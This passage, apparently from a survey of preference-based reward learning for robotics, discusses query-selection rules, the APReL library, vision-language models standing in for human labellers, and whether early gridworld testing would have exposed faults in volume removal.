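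Other researchers tried to get more information from each person. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, supplemented comparisons with questions about which feature mattered. In a laboratory study of driving style, the learned rewards were closer to people's preferences than those learned from comparisons alone, and people preferred the resulting behaviour. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to form a prior and comparisons to refine it.

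*APReL*, by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, describes a software library that now brings together many of these methods. The library offers five families of query rule, including volume removal and information gain, along with several ways to build batches and model human answers. It works with any simulator that uses the common Gym interface, so a researcher could run the same query rule on a gridworld and a driving task. Its main limitation is that it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

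### When an AI model answers the questions

Recent robotics research often queries a *vision-language model*, an AI model that processes images and text, instead of a person. *SPEAR* (2026) describes an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, in which the model compares pairs of images and the learner infers a reward from these comparisons. *SPEAR* is designed for models that are expensive to query and may decline to answer, so choosing questions well still matters.

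Some methods reduce human feedback and others remove it. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines a model's answers with a few human ones, and performs similarly to or better than existing methods with half as much human feedback. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data that needed no human labels to compare robot behaviours. In simulation, its judgements were accurate even for tasks and instructions not in its training data.

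A complete ranking of four items can also provide more information than one comparison, up to 4.6 bits instead of at most one. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests group rankings by a vision-language model on simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. During training, the robot is transparent in the images so that it doesn't block the view.

People largely agree about whether a drawer is open, so a model can judge such tasks in their place. But a model has no direct access to a particular passenger's preferred distance from the car ahead. It may also repeat its mistakes, and a learner that treats each answer as independent then becomes overconfident because it counts each repetition as new evidence.

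Merker and colleagues use a language model only to estimate which features are irrelevant to a task, and a person still answers the questions. The robot treats each answer as evidence only about the features it asked the person to focus on. This is valid only to the extent that people follow the instruction. If the robot asks about distance to people but someone chooses a trajectory because it keeps the coffee level, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion.

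### Did skipping the grid stage cost anything?

Volume removal, a rule for choosing which questions to ask people, is the strongest evidence that skipping tests on small grids delayed the discovery of a fault. On a small grid, a researcher can score every possible question and see which ones the rule prefers, without errors from an imperfect search. Ties are also common. An open 5×5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, all with the same reward if the cells are alike, and volume removal gives its highest score to a question comparing any two of them. An exhaustive test would probably have exposed this fault before people had to choose between options they couldn't tell apart. The proof of the fault came two years after the method.

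Earlier gridworld research might also have helped in deciding what a learner's questions should be used to find out. Cohn and colleagues had shown by 2011 that a learner can ask fewer questions by ignoring rewards that don't affect its behaviour. According to Bıyık and colleagues, rules for choosing comparisons to find the best trajectory, rather than to learn the full reward, appeared only in 2020.

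However, the simulators already provided one of the grid's main advantages. Researchers hid a known set of weights, simulated the answers and measured how close the learner came to those weights. Working with people also revealed things that no simulated expert would have, such as that one person saw collisions as near misses. Knowledge of small problems didn't reliably prevent the mistake either, since action entropy for IRL appeared 12 years after Houlsby and colleagues had explained the fault.

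DriveIRL's main weakness was a list of trajectories that didn't suit real traffic, so testing it on a grid, which has no real traffic, would have helped little. The Google Maps team did use a synthetic street grid, but only to test methods meant to speed up the calculations. One method was numerically unstable. Another was faster on networks of up to about 10,000 nodes but had no advantage on larger ones, so testing on small grids alone would have made it look worth using.

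Skipping the grid probably delayed preference learning somewhat and did very little harm to the road systems. The missing test for preference learning could have used a list of simulated car trajectories instead of a grid. A list of 100 trajectories contains only 4,950 different pairs, and a computer could have scored them all, along with each trajectory paired with itself.
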